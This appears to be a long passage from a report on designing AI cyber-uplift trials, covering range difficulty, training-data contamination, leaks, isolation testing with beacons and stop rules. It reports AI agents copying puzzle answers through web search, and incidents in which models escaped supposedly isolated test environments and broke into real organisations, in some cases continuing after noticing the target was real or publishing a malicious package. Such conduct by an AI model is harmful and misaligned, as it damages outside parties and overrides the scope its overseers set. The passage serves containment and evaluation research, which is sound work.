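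Ghanem describes several ways to find out what it takes for a model to solve a hard task. A person can attempt the challenge and ask the model questions, an agent can do the work while a person gives it hints, or the agent can work alone. An uplift trial has to specify which arrangement the AI arm uses, because a model that advises a person may have a very different effect from one that operates the computer itself.

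The AI arm can score higher or lower than an agent does alone. People can make an agent less successful by misdirecting it, but Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The two measurements also differ because an agent that solves a range in every run can still take too long for many people in the AI arm to succeed within the trial. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The figure of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post is presumably GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.) In a trial with 16 hours of working time, like GAMBiT, a participant who started GPT-6.2 Astra in the first minute would have only about an even chance that it would finish. With GPT-6 Astra, most participants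 would run out of time.

### Starting further along the path

Designers can make a range easier by giving participants initial access, as AISI does in its own ranges. This keeps participants from spending the whole session outside the network, but it removes a stage at which a model might help. That is a real concern because RAND found that the uplift for novices was concentrated in the first questions. If those questions covered the work needed to get in, a trial that began inside the network could miss most of the effect. The uplift it measured would apply only to attackers who already had a foothold.

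Researchers can also prepare several starting points along the path. In the insurance firm, a participant might start on the sales laptop, on the jobs server as an ordinary user, or on the jobs server with administrator rights. A later start makes a large difference on a long path. Suppose again that people get past each step 80% of the time without the model and 90% with it, and that the path has 32 steps. About 3% of the AI arm would finish, and almost nobody in the control arm. If everyone started with ten steps left, 35% of the AI arm and 11% of the control arm would finish.

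Randomly assigning people to different starting points would show where the model helps, but it divides the sample. With 50 people in each arm and three starting points, each comparison would have only about 17 people per arm. With a small sample, it may be better to start everyone at the beginning and, at a fixed time, move anyone who is stuck to the next starting point. Researchers would record the failure at the earlier stage before moving the person, and the main result would count only completions achieved without being moved ahead. This design would also provide data on the later stages from people who would never have reached them.

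People who were moved would still lack what they should have learned earlier. For example, someone placed on the jobs server might not know that the payments server exists, so both arms need the same short briefing at each starting point.

### Hints

The best measurements of how hints affect a range's difficulty come from *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, in which Liu and colleagues built eight ranges and had six AI agents attempt them without human help at three hint levels. At Level 0, an agent received only the addresses of the entry points. Level 1 added a map of the internal network. Level 2 also named specific software flaws or gave details of other weaknesses, such as where to find leaked credentials. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, averaged over three attempts.

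| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

The map made almost no difference. The six models averaged 14.8% without it and 13.9% with it, and the small fall is probably chance. Naming the weaknesses raised the average to 23.0%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts that it refused to continue, so they are less certain than the rest.

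Hints worked differently on a separate set of tasks, in which the agents looked for flaws in single web applications. Level 1 gave the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.1% to 32.1%. When Level 2 added the type of flaw, the score rose only to 33.0%. The agents' main difficulty was finding the right page, so a hint about location helped far more than the map did in the ranges.

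People may respond differently, since a beginner who has never used a scanning tool might get more from a map than an agent that can scan a subnet in seconds. Still, the results show that designers can't assume that more information will make a range easier, or that one hint will help everyone equally. Claude Opus 4.7 doubled its score between Level 0 and Level 2, while GLM-5.1 gained about three points.

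That unevenness matters because a hint can change the uplift as well as the difficulty. If researchers tell both arms that a scheduled task on the jobs server has insecure permissions, the control arm no longer has to recognise a weakness that a model might have spotted for the AI arm, so the uplift shrinks. But the hint also gives the AI arm something precise to ask about, and the uplift could grow if the model explains such permissions well.

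Giving hints on request can also hide part of the uplift, because people with a model will probably ask it before they ask the organisers, leaving the control arm to receive more of the organisers' help. Releasing the same hint to everyone after, say, three hours avoids this and lets researchers compare the arms just before the hint.

### Time limits

Adjusting the time limit changes the difficulty without altering the network. Suppose that 5% of the control arm would finish within 4 hours, 20% within 8, 50% within 16, 80% within 32 and 90% within 64. If the model halves the time everyone needs, the AI arm's success rate at any limit is the control arm's rate at twice that limit. The same help would then produce an uplift of 15 percentage points with a 4-hour limit, 30 with 8 or 16 hours, and 10 with 32.

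Researchers should choose the time limit for the main result before the trial, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer. They should also record when each person reaches each stage, because a curve of success over time shows a benefit that a single deadline could hide. A short limit favours a fast agent over a careful person, so the trial would exaggerate the value of speed if the real attackers of concern have weeks.

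### Pilot runs

Trying a range is a better way to judge its difficulty than relying on its designers' labels. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on security challenges in four grades of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, so for that model the three labels were almost useless as a guide to difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% of the same three grades. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, so that grade could not distinguish them, but the other three showed a clear difference. A trial with people could also include objectives of several difficulties, as long as the researchers name the main objective in advance.

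A small pilot without the model can show that the range is too hard. If 30% of participants would succeed unaided, the chance that ten testers all fail is under 3% ($0.7^{10}$), so ten failures are a good reason to make the range easier. But the pilot can't set the difficulty precisely. Even if it had 20 testers and 6 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

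The pilot testers must also resemble the eventual participants, because unusually strong testers would make the range look too easy. IARPA's data from an earlier hacking study include answers to a six-question skill test with easy, medium and hard items, plus three questions about experience. Giving both groups a similar set of questions would show whether the testers are stronger than the participants.

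The current model needs a separate pilot with several runs, because agents are inconsistent. In Liu and colleagues' ranges, GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the tasks in an average attempt, but 43.9% at least once in three attempts. Its success also varied greatly between ranges. The best agents took over nearly all of some networks but got no further than the entry point in others, so a moderate average can hide a floor effect on one range and a ceiling effect on another.

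A few testers should then attack the range with the model, through the same interface the AI arm will use. Their results show whether people can use the agent's ability to succeed. If the agent finishes every time but assisted testers often fail, the range can still measure how well people use the model. If all the testers finish within an hour, a harder objective or a later version of the range would be more useful, especially for comparing two models.

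A reasonable starting target is for 20% to 40% of people to succeed without the model, which leaves room for a large improvement. Researchers should run the pilot with the model last, as close to the trial as possible, and then keep both the model and the difficulty fixed.

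## When the model already knows the target

A range can be easier for the AI arm simply because the model's training data included the specific target or its published solution, which is called *contamination*. If the training data had included a web page reproducing the insurance firm's handover note, the model could give a participant the password before anyone opened the shared folder. This would count as uplift in the trial, although it wouldn't help anyone attack a different firm.

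### What counts as contamination

The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes general knowledge. If a model explains how to recognise a careless permission on a scheduled task, that help should count towards the uplift, because a real attacker could get it from the model too. Researchers can distinguish general knowledge from knowledge of the target by asking whether the information would still be useful on another network running the same software. The explanation of scheduled tasks would still be useful there, but the name of the account that does the firm's overnight copying would not.

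Participants may also remember a lab, perhaps because they practised on it last year. They then succeed with or without the model, which shrinks the measured uplift. Ranges that an earlier attacker has left open also shrink it. Researchers can reduce the effect of remembered labs by asking participants beforehand which labs they have used.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, distinguish cheating, which is finding a solution during the test, from memorising it in training. When they gave an AI agent a web search tool, its success rate on 180 puzzles from old contests rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them it copied the answer directly. In one case it installed a software package published with the puzzles and read the answer from it.

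A model that has not memorized anything about a lab can still find the solution if its tools can access the internet or a library of walkthroughs. Peng and colleagues list several attack systems whose reference libraries include puzzle solutions. Anyone giving the AI arm a ready-made system has to check the system's library as well as the model.

### Why public labs are exposed

GOAD, the free Windows lab, is built from public configuration files that contain its accounts and passwords, and people have published walkthroughs of it. Research adds to this material. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) had AI agents attack GOAD and put all their raw logs online. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) tests nine models and prints the lab's machine names, addresses and a working login. The instructions for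 his comparison runs also named GOAD, so those models didn't have to recognise the lab.

Other public targets have the same problem. VulnHub offers complete virtual machines with planted weaknesses. Vulhub, a separate project, packages known flaws in real software as containers, with instructions for reproducing them. The training company Hack The Box retires machines from its active list, and players then publish their solutions. Peng and colleagues report that one research team excluded Hack The Box machines from its tests because so many solutions were public.

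A model can know something about a range that copies a famous breach even if it has never seen the range's code. For example, a model that has read about the Equifax breach knows roughly what to look for in MHBench's copy of it.

A model may not have learned published material, because developers can filter it out of the training data. *MiST* (2026), a project to train language models for security work, removed about 3.78% of its candidate training samples this way. But developers usually filter for the tests they plan to report, and an uplift trial's range is unlikely to be one of them. High scores don't prove memorisation either. Leading models can solve most of a set of 23 puzzles drawn from Vulhub and other public collections, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, but the puzzles are also fairly easy.

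### Which way the bias runs

Suppose researchers run a trial on two equally difficult labs, one public and one private. In the control arm, 30% of participants succeed on each lab. In the AI arm, 60% succeed on the public lab and 45% on the private one. The uplift is 30 points on the public lab and 15 on the private one, so up to 15 points of the public result may come from the model recalling the lab.

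This assumes that the control arm can't find the walkthrough. If both arms can search the web, the bias may reverse. The last row of the table assumes that, in each arm, half of the participants who would otherwise fail succeed because of the walkthrough, and that the model's recall adds nothing once participants have the walkthrough.

| Target | Control arm succeeds | AI arm succeeds | Measured uplift |
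|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Public lab, control arm without the web | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Public lab, both arms find the walkthrough | 65% | 72.5% | 7.5 points |

Web access therefore doesn't fix a trial on a public lab. In this example, the model appears twice as helpful as it really is in one version and half as helpful in the other. On a private range, a web search finds only general material, which a real attacker without the model could also find.

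Recall can also worsen the AI arm's results. If researchers change a public lab's passwords and move its weaknesses, a model that recognises the lab may confidently recommend the old route. A participant could lose an hour trying it, and the measured uplift would then be too low.

### What the public–private comparison assumes

The 15-point estimate depends on the labs being equally difficult for both arms. Equal success rates in the control arm support this assumption but don't prove it. The public lab might rely on standard misconfigurations, which models explain well, and the private lab on clues scattered through staff documents. The model would then help less on the private lab even if it had never seen either lab, and part of the 15 points would not be due to recall.

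Participants who already know a public lab can also hide a difference in difficulty between it and a private one. If 30% of the control arm solves each lab, but 10% already knew the public lab and all of them solved it, then only about 22% of the others solved the public lab. It is therefore harder for newcomers than the private one.

The comparison also needs many people. With 50 in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −11 to +41 points. A study would need about 316 people per group, or more than 1,260 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

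Testing the model alone is much cheaper. If an agent's success rates on the two labs were 60% and 45%, about 170 runs on each would be enough to detect the difference. Incalmo runs cost at most $15 each, and at that price the 340 runs would cost $5,100. They would show whether the agent does better on the public lab. Researchers would still need to test people without the model to show that the labs are equally hard, and the agent's advantage on the public lab may not equal that of a person it assists.

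### Asking the model and reading the logs

The simplest test for contamination is to ask the model about the lab without giving it access. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this with puzzles that involve working out what a compiled program does. Each model received a puzzle's description without the program and was asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced exactly 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, an educational contest (consistent with 2 of 27), and got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9%. On NYU-CTF, a set of harder contest puzzles, no model produced a complete flag, and partial matches reached at most 3.3%.

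For a range, the equivalent test would be to ask the model for machine names, account names and the next step along the path. Researchers should ask the same questions about an invented lab, because a model will guess some plausible names correctly. They should also ask about GOAD, to check that the questions can reveal recall when it exists. Even then, finding no recall is only mildly reassuring, because a model that can't name a lab's servers may still recognise the lab once it sees a list of them.

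Logs provide a second kind of evidence. Happe and Cito searched their GOAD logs for passwords the agent had used before finding them, and found none. This is encouraging, but the models they tested date from early 2025, and the check can't detect an agent that remembers which server to attack and then finds the password there normally.

In a trial with people, researchers can compare the chat record with the range's logs to see whether a planted name or password ever appears in the model's replies before the participant has come across it. Unusual passwords work best, since anyone might guess a weak one. If the range is an altered public lab, the lab's old passwords are also useful, because one that appears in the model's replies but no longer anywhere in the range must have come from outside. If this happened in 5% of sessions, researchers who checked 50 sessions would have a 92% chance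 of seeing it at least once.

Recall can be much more blatant. Peng and colleagues describe earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a whole attack in one response, including the target's supposed replies, without running any commands. It did this in 38.4% of its attempts on one set of old public puzzles, and solutions leaked in 14.1%.

A correct answer without a visible attack doesn't prove recall, however. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that six newer models recovered from public puzzles. The logs contained a real exploit for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the puzzle set. Human reviewers examined the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and judged that the models had worked out 115 and recalled 9.

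Those 9 are less than 1% of the recovered flags, so word-for-word recall of answers seems rare in these puzzles. The method would miss a model that remembered the right technique for a particular puzzle and applied it correctly. The check is also hard to automate. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search on the commands that produced the flags, but it marked 28.2% of the properly supported successes as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was practically useless for telling them apart.

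### Changing the target

Researchers can also change details that shouldn't affect the difficulty and see whether the model does worse. Benkraouda and colleagues renamed puzzles or paraphrased their descriptions, then retested each model on the ones it had previously solved. The table shows the percentage each model solved again.

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
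|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Codex | 95 | 95 | 81 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 95 | 70 | 75 |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents rely partly on surface cues but mostly on real analysis. Oddly, though, scores fell most on NYU-CTF, where the models had shown almost no memory of the flags, and barely changed on picoCTF, where they had shown some.

Chance could explain much of this, because each model had only one attempt at each version and the rerun included only puzzles it had already solved. If GPT-5 solves such puzzles 70% of the time, it would fail 30% of the reruns even if nothing had changed. The picoCTF puzzles are easier, so repeated attempts would nearly always succeed. Rerunning the unchanged puzzles as well would separate chance from the effect of the new names.

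Renaming is the weakest change to a range. GOAD with new names would still have the same machines, domains and trust relationships, and a model might recognise that arrangement. Moving weaknesses to other machines and changing what each credential unlocks makes the published route useless. These changes may also alter the difficulty, so people without the model have to attempt both versions.

### Targets newer than the model

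A target created after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests in 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the new puzzles, compared with 14.4% of the old ones, which date from 2017 to 2023. The contests' public ratings suggest that the old and new puzzles are similarly difficult, but Lee and colleagues consider the ratings too crude to separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. The models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are well behind current ones.

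Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by instructing two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the task. Successes on the old puzzles fell from 49 out of 360 (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%), and they attribute much of the drop to contamination. But a model can't reliably ignore what it has memorized when told to, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using general knowledge. The difference of 14 successes could also be due to chance.

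*AICrypto* (2025), a set of cryptography tests, provides evidence on the other side. Official solutions were online for 85 of its 150 puzzles, but models did no better on those than on the other 65, and tended to do worse. This shows that a published solution doesn't automatically raise a model's score. It doesn't rule out contamination, because the 85 puzzles may have been harder and players may have published solutions to some of the others.

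These studies show that models memorise some public solutions, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and none of them measures how much recall helps a person in a multi-host range. A private range avoids the problem, so building one is more sensible than running a trial on GOAD and trying to subtract the effect of recall afterwards.

A range also stops being new once models are trained on later data. Cybench, a widely used set of puzzles, chose contests from 2022 to 2024 because they were recent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data extends to early 2025, after all of those contests.

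### Whether familiar flaws make a range unrealistic

One counterargument is that real networks are also full of well-documented flaws. Companies run old software, and an attacker whose model has memorized how to exploit it has an advantage. A range containing only flaws absent from models' training data would underestimate the threat.

Unlike knowledge of a flaw, memorized details of a lab don't help a model attack real companies. In Vulhub, for example, a model may know how a flaw in a common web server works, which would help against any company that runs the server. It may also remember the port number and test file in Vulhub's own container, which would help only against Vulhub. Researchers can keep the flaw and change the surroundings by installing the vulnerable software themselves with different settings and placing it in a network of their own design.

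Peng and colleagues object that hiding a lab's name doesn't remove a model's memory of how to exploit its flaws. In an uplift trial, that memory is mostly what researchers want to measure, provided the same exploits would work on other networks.

Jiang and colleagues built RangeFactory's ranges partly from Vulhub. Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges when given only the entry point and the goal, and 20.1% when also given a map. When it also received the names of the services, the reference numbers of their flaws and the necessary credentials, it completed 55.7%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's prior familiarity with the flaws may explain part of the gain. An attacker would also benefit from most of that familiarity after identifying the software.

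A model can also know about a flaw without being able to exploit it. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, about 57% of the attempts identified the correct flaw but failed to produce a working exploit. A range with well-known flaws can therefore still be a real test, as long as its layout, credentials and clues are new.

### Leaks during and after the trial

Each person who uses a private range makes a leak more likely. Participants may describe the range to colleagues or post a solution, and the trial's own records contain dozens of attempts at it. Leaks mainly threaten later trials, because a new leak can't add to what a model learned in training that is already complete, though a web search could still find the leaked solution.

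Attack logs need particular care because developers may train on them deliberately. Milner and colleagues describe CTF-Dojo, which trained agents on 486 successful puzzle attempts and improved their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 complete logs of attacks on their ranges, but release the full logs and the attack instructions only under a controlled policy for research use. Happe and Cito published everything.

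The AI arm's chats could also leak the range. Participants will paste in file listings, error messages and probably the handover note, so a model provider that keeps the chats could end up with details of most of the range. Before the trial, researchers should get the provider's written agreement not to train on the chats and to delete them by a fixed date. The agreement should also cover chats from the pilot runs, which may reveal just as much.

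### Publishing the range or keeping it secret

Without a trial's range, other researchers can't fully replicate the trial or look for mistakes such as the router error in Zero Energy. But publishing the range exposes it to the next generation of models. Secrecy also costs money. Ghanem points out that public puzzles come with free data on how well people do, because hundreds have already attempted them. AISI commissioned its own puzzles partly because the solutions to public ones had leaked, and it then had to arrange for people to attempt the new ones.

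Some projects mark their files with a *canary string*, unique text that developers can search for to exclude the files from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on the files. The security company XBOW used one in its 104 custom-made puzzles, which it also kept secret until release. But developers have to choose to exclude the marked files, and a participant's blog post about the range wouldn't contain the string.

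XBOW's puzzles also show that the protection is temporary. XBOW released them in 2024, so when Peng and colleagues chose them in 2026 to limit contamination, the newer models in the comparison could already have been trained on them.

A compromise is to give a few outside groups access to the range if they agree not to share it or send it to a model that keeps data. They could check the attack path, the scoring and the logs. Everyone else could have a second range with the same types of weakness but a different layout and different clues. A result on the second range would replicate the original only if the two were equally hard.

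Keeping a range secret permanently seems hard to justify. Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so a range kept secret for years may already be too easy. Researchers could set a release date before the trial, perhaps a year after the trial ends, and publish the range then unless they can show it is still useful for another trial.

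## Keeping live exploits inside the range

Attacks can leak out of a range, as well as information about it. Participants run working exploits against real operating systems, and the same exploits would work on a hospital's server if a command reached one. Researchers have to prevent four kinds of accident:

- Attack traffic reaches a system outside the range.
- A malicious file leaves, over the network or on somebody's memory stick.
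- A participant gets into another participant's copy.
- A participant gets into the *management network*, from which staff control the range.

The first two can harm people outside the trial. The third spoils two participants' results at once. The fourth can lead to all the others, because someone in the management network could open the firewall, switch off the logs or read the scripted solution.

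### Layers of protection

The outer layer separates the range from everything else its owner runs. A university could keep its copies of the insurance firm's network on dedicated physical servers, or in a cloud account with no access to its other accounts. A participant who compromised the hypervisor would then control only machines that belong to the range. Outsiders would still be at risk if those machines had an internet connection.

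The next layer is a network with no route out. Mistakes are easier to notice on this kind of network than on one that allows all traffic except to a list of dangerous destinations. If researchers forget to permit a connection, something doesn't work and a participant complains, but nobody complains about a forgotten block because everything still works. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends the closed design for tests of AI agents where possible, with a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave. An uplift trial needs at most one entry on that list, the AI arm's connection to its model.

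Engineers may open a closed network's firewall to update Windows hosts, install a missing tool on a start box, or activate a licence, and then forget to close it. Internal copies of the update and package servers remove most of these reasons to open it. If researchers fill the copies before the trial and then freeze them, every participant also gets the same software versions.

The hypervisor's control panel, the snapshots and the collected logs belong on the management network, which needs its own connections and staff accounts. Staff can watch a host's screen through the hypervisor without logging in over the network that participants are attacking. Health checks are a weak spot because they may need a test account on every host, which a good participant will probably find. The account's password should differ between copies and give no access to the management network.

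Participants may still be able to reach some of the machines that run a range. GAMBiT put such machines off limits, and Beltz and colleagues list four forbidden blocks of addresses and one single address. The start box was in one of the blocks. The project logged violations, but researchers can learn of a mistake from a log only after it has happened, so it is safer if the firewall also blocks the traffic.

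One of GAMBiT's forbidden blocks and the single address are public, so they have real owners. Range designers sometimes borrow public addresses to make a network look realistic. This is harmless while the range is sealed, but if the range had a route to the internet, a scan of a borrowed address could reach the real owner's systems.

### A network that only seemed isolated

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

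All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an AI security company. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection until the July review. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, but the same mistake could happen on an enterprise range.

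In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, attacked the real one instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques.

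The false assurance made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually noted in all four runs that the system was real, and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison of the three models, but containment clearly can't depend on a model noticing that its target is real.

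Researchers could repeat this error with people by telling them that everything they can reach is part of the exercise. It would be safer to list the addresses in scope and tell participants to stop and call a supervisor if they see any others. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where to look for the flag, and the company thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the problem.

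Designers can also avoid giving the fictional firm a domain name that a real company uses. Domains ending in .example or .test are reserved, so no real company can have one. If those endings look too artificial, the researchers can register the fictional firm's domain themselves.

A written agreement with a supplier doesn't fix any of this. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that the scope of a test can be correct while the environment is wrong. Anyone who rents a range should test its isolation themselves and ask the supplier to record the exact configuration used in each session. If the supplier discovers a fault three months later, that record will show which participants it affected.

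### Testing isolation with a beacon

The most direct test is to try to get out. Researchers set up a *beacon*, a server on the public internet that they own and that records every message it receives. Before each session, a script then does the following:

1. It contacts the beacon from a machine outside the range, to confirm that the beacon is working.
2. It tries to contact the beacon from every host and start box, both by name and by numerical address, using each kind of traffic those machines can send. Every message carries a code for the machine and the time.
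3. It checks the beacon's log for any of the codes sent from inside the range.
4. It repeats the attempts against listening programs in the other copies and on the management network.

Without the first step, an empty log might only mean that the beacon was switched off. The beacon's log is also better evidence than an error message on the host, because a firewall may let a message out but block the reply. The host then reports a failure even though the message arrived.

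The fourth step needs care if every copy uses the same addresses, as GAMBiT's did, because an attempt to reach another copy's payments server would reach the one in the copy it came from. Each listening program should therefore check for codes from other copies, and researchers should give some listeners addresses that exist nowhere else.

Every host needs to be tested, because a sample can miss one that has a route out of the range. Twenty copies of a 40-host range contain 800 hosts, and if one of them has a route out, a random sample of 80 has only a 10% chance of including it. Testing six kinds of traffic from all 800 would take 4,800 attempts, which a script can make in minutes if the hosts run it at the same time.

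An empty log covers only the kinds of traffic the script tried, at the time it tried them. An engineer could open a route an hour later, so a sensor at the edge of the range should keep monitoring traffic during the session. A strong model may also find a route the script's author didn't think of, just as models got through Zero Energy without a planted path. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but that testers use AI systems for this only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

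### The other cases and what changed

Other Irregular clients besides Anthropic were affected. Meta confirmed in August that Irregular was involved in an incident with one of Meta's models. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients were affected. By November, Google had also disclosed an incident in a test that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A security company's co-founder writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the breach happened in May and Google took roughly four months to confirm it.

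Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that human error and time pressure were to blame. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that the company fixed them on the same day. He presumably means the day somebody discovered the fault, because the incidents at Anthropic alone were spread over months before anyone noticed it.

It is unclear how widespread the fault was. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently. Irregular has since described further work on documenting how it sets up tests, sharing evidence and rechecking its environments.

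Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised broader continuous monitoring of test records, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on suppliers. It also engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate for an initial eight weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* adds that METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

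AISI's own incident was different because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which the model then used to take unauthorised actions. AISI wanted its agents to have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

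An uplift trial can do without attacks that reach the internet because it compares two groups on a fixed network. Participants who need to look something up can use a separate laptop with no connection to the range, as they did in the Tularosa study. Lahav and AISI both say, however, that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to test some models' hacking ability.

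Safeguards inside the model are a poor substitute for a closed network. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards that come with its public models, and says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nobody outside the company can check this claim without the logs. Even if the claim is true, people in the AI arm will be trying to get as much help with attacks as they can, and some may find ways around a refusal.

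### Why spot checks are not enough

Researchers might hope to catch a breach by reading a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic's numbers show how unlikely this is to work. If somebody had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs would have been about

$1-\left(1-\dfrac{1000}{141006}\right)^6\approx 4.2\%$

A sample of 10,000 records would have had a 36% chance of including at least one of the three incidents. A 95% chance would have required about 55,400 records. A 95% chance of including all three would have required about 137,400 records, or 97% of the total, because two of the incidents happened in only one run each. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every breach they read.

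A targeted search works much better than random sampling. Anthropic used AI agents to search its records and identified all three incidents within a day. But the search covered only the 141,006 runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and that belief was partly wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was in a set of records the company had missed, so no sample of the original 141,006 runs could have included it.

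Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding out that a network could reach the internet by searching so many records takes a lot of work.

A trial with 100 people has far fewer records, and researchers could read them all, but they would do so too late. The malicious package ran on 15 systems in the hour or so before it was removed, so a review the next morning would not have prevented any of the harm. Researchers also cannot rely on victims to alert them. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

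Traffic leaving a sealed range is much easier to detect with a sensor at the range's edge than by reading transcripts. The only outgoing connection should be the one to the model, so the sensor can raise an alarm as soon as it detects another, without anyone having to judge what the participant or the model intended.

### Stop rules and disposal

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it quickly, because a scan of 9,000 targets takes just 15 minutes at ten targets a second. The range therefore needs a *stop switch* that cuts its outside connections and pauses the virtual machines. Pausing is better than switching off because it preserves each machine's memory. The switch should work from the management network, so that a participant who has damaged the range can't disable it, and staff should test it before the first session.

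Researchers also have to decide in advance what triggers a stop and how much of the range it affects. One possible set of rules is:

| Event | Immediate action | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| The edge sensor or the beacon detects outgoing traffic | Cut all outside connections and pause every copy | Staff find the cause and repeat the beacon test on every host |
| Traffic from one copy appears in another | Pause every copy on the servers involved | Staff repair the separation and check both copies for changes |
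| A participant reaches the management network | Pause every copy | Staff change the management passwords and check the logs and firewall |
| A participant tries a forbidden address and the firewall blocks it | Pause that copy and ask the participant what happened | The supervisor is satisfied that it was an accident |
| Monitoring fails | Pause the copies that nobody can observe | Monitoring works again |

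Stopping everyone for every alarm would interrupt the trial too often. If each of 20 copies has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a session, false alarms would stop about 18% of sessions ($1-0.99^{20}$). A complete stop is justified when traffic may be reaching outsiders, but not when the firewall has already blocked an attempt inside one copy.

Stop rules can bias the estimate in the same way as broken ranges if they end more sessions in one arm, perhaps because models often suggest scanning too widely. If the true success rates are again 50% and 30%, ending 10% of sessions in the AI arm and 2% in the control arm would reduce the measured uplift from 20 points to about 16. A real attacker wouldn't have to stop after scanning the wrong address, so it is better to pause after a first accident, give back the lost time, and end a session only for deliberate or repeated violations.

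Anyone in the room should be able to use the stop switch, but only a named person should be able to allow a restart. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American agencies want monitors, logs, permitted-destination lists and shutdown mechanisms checked before agents restart. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they also want senior leaders to accept the remaining risk first.

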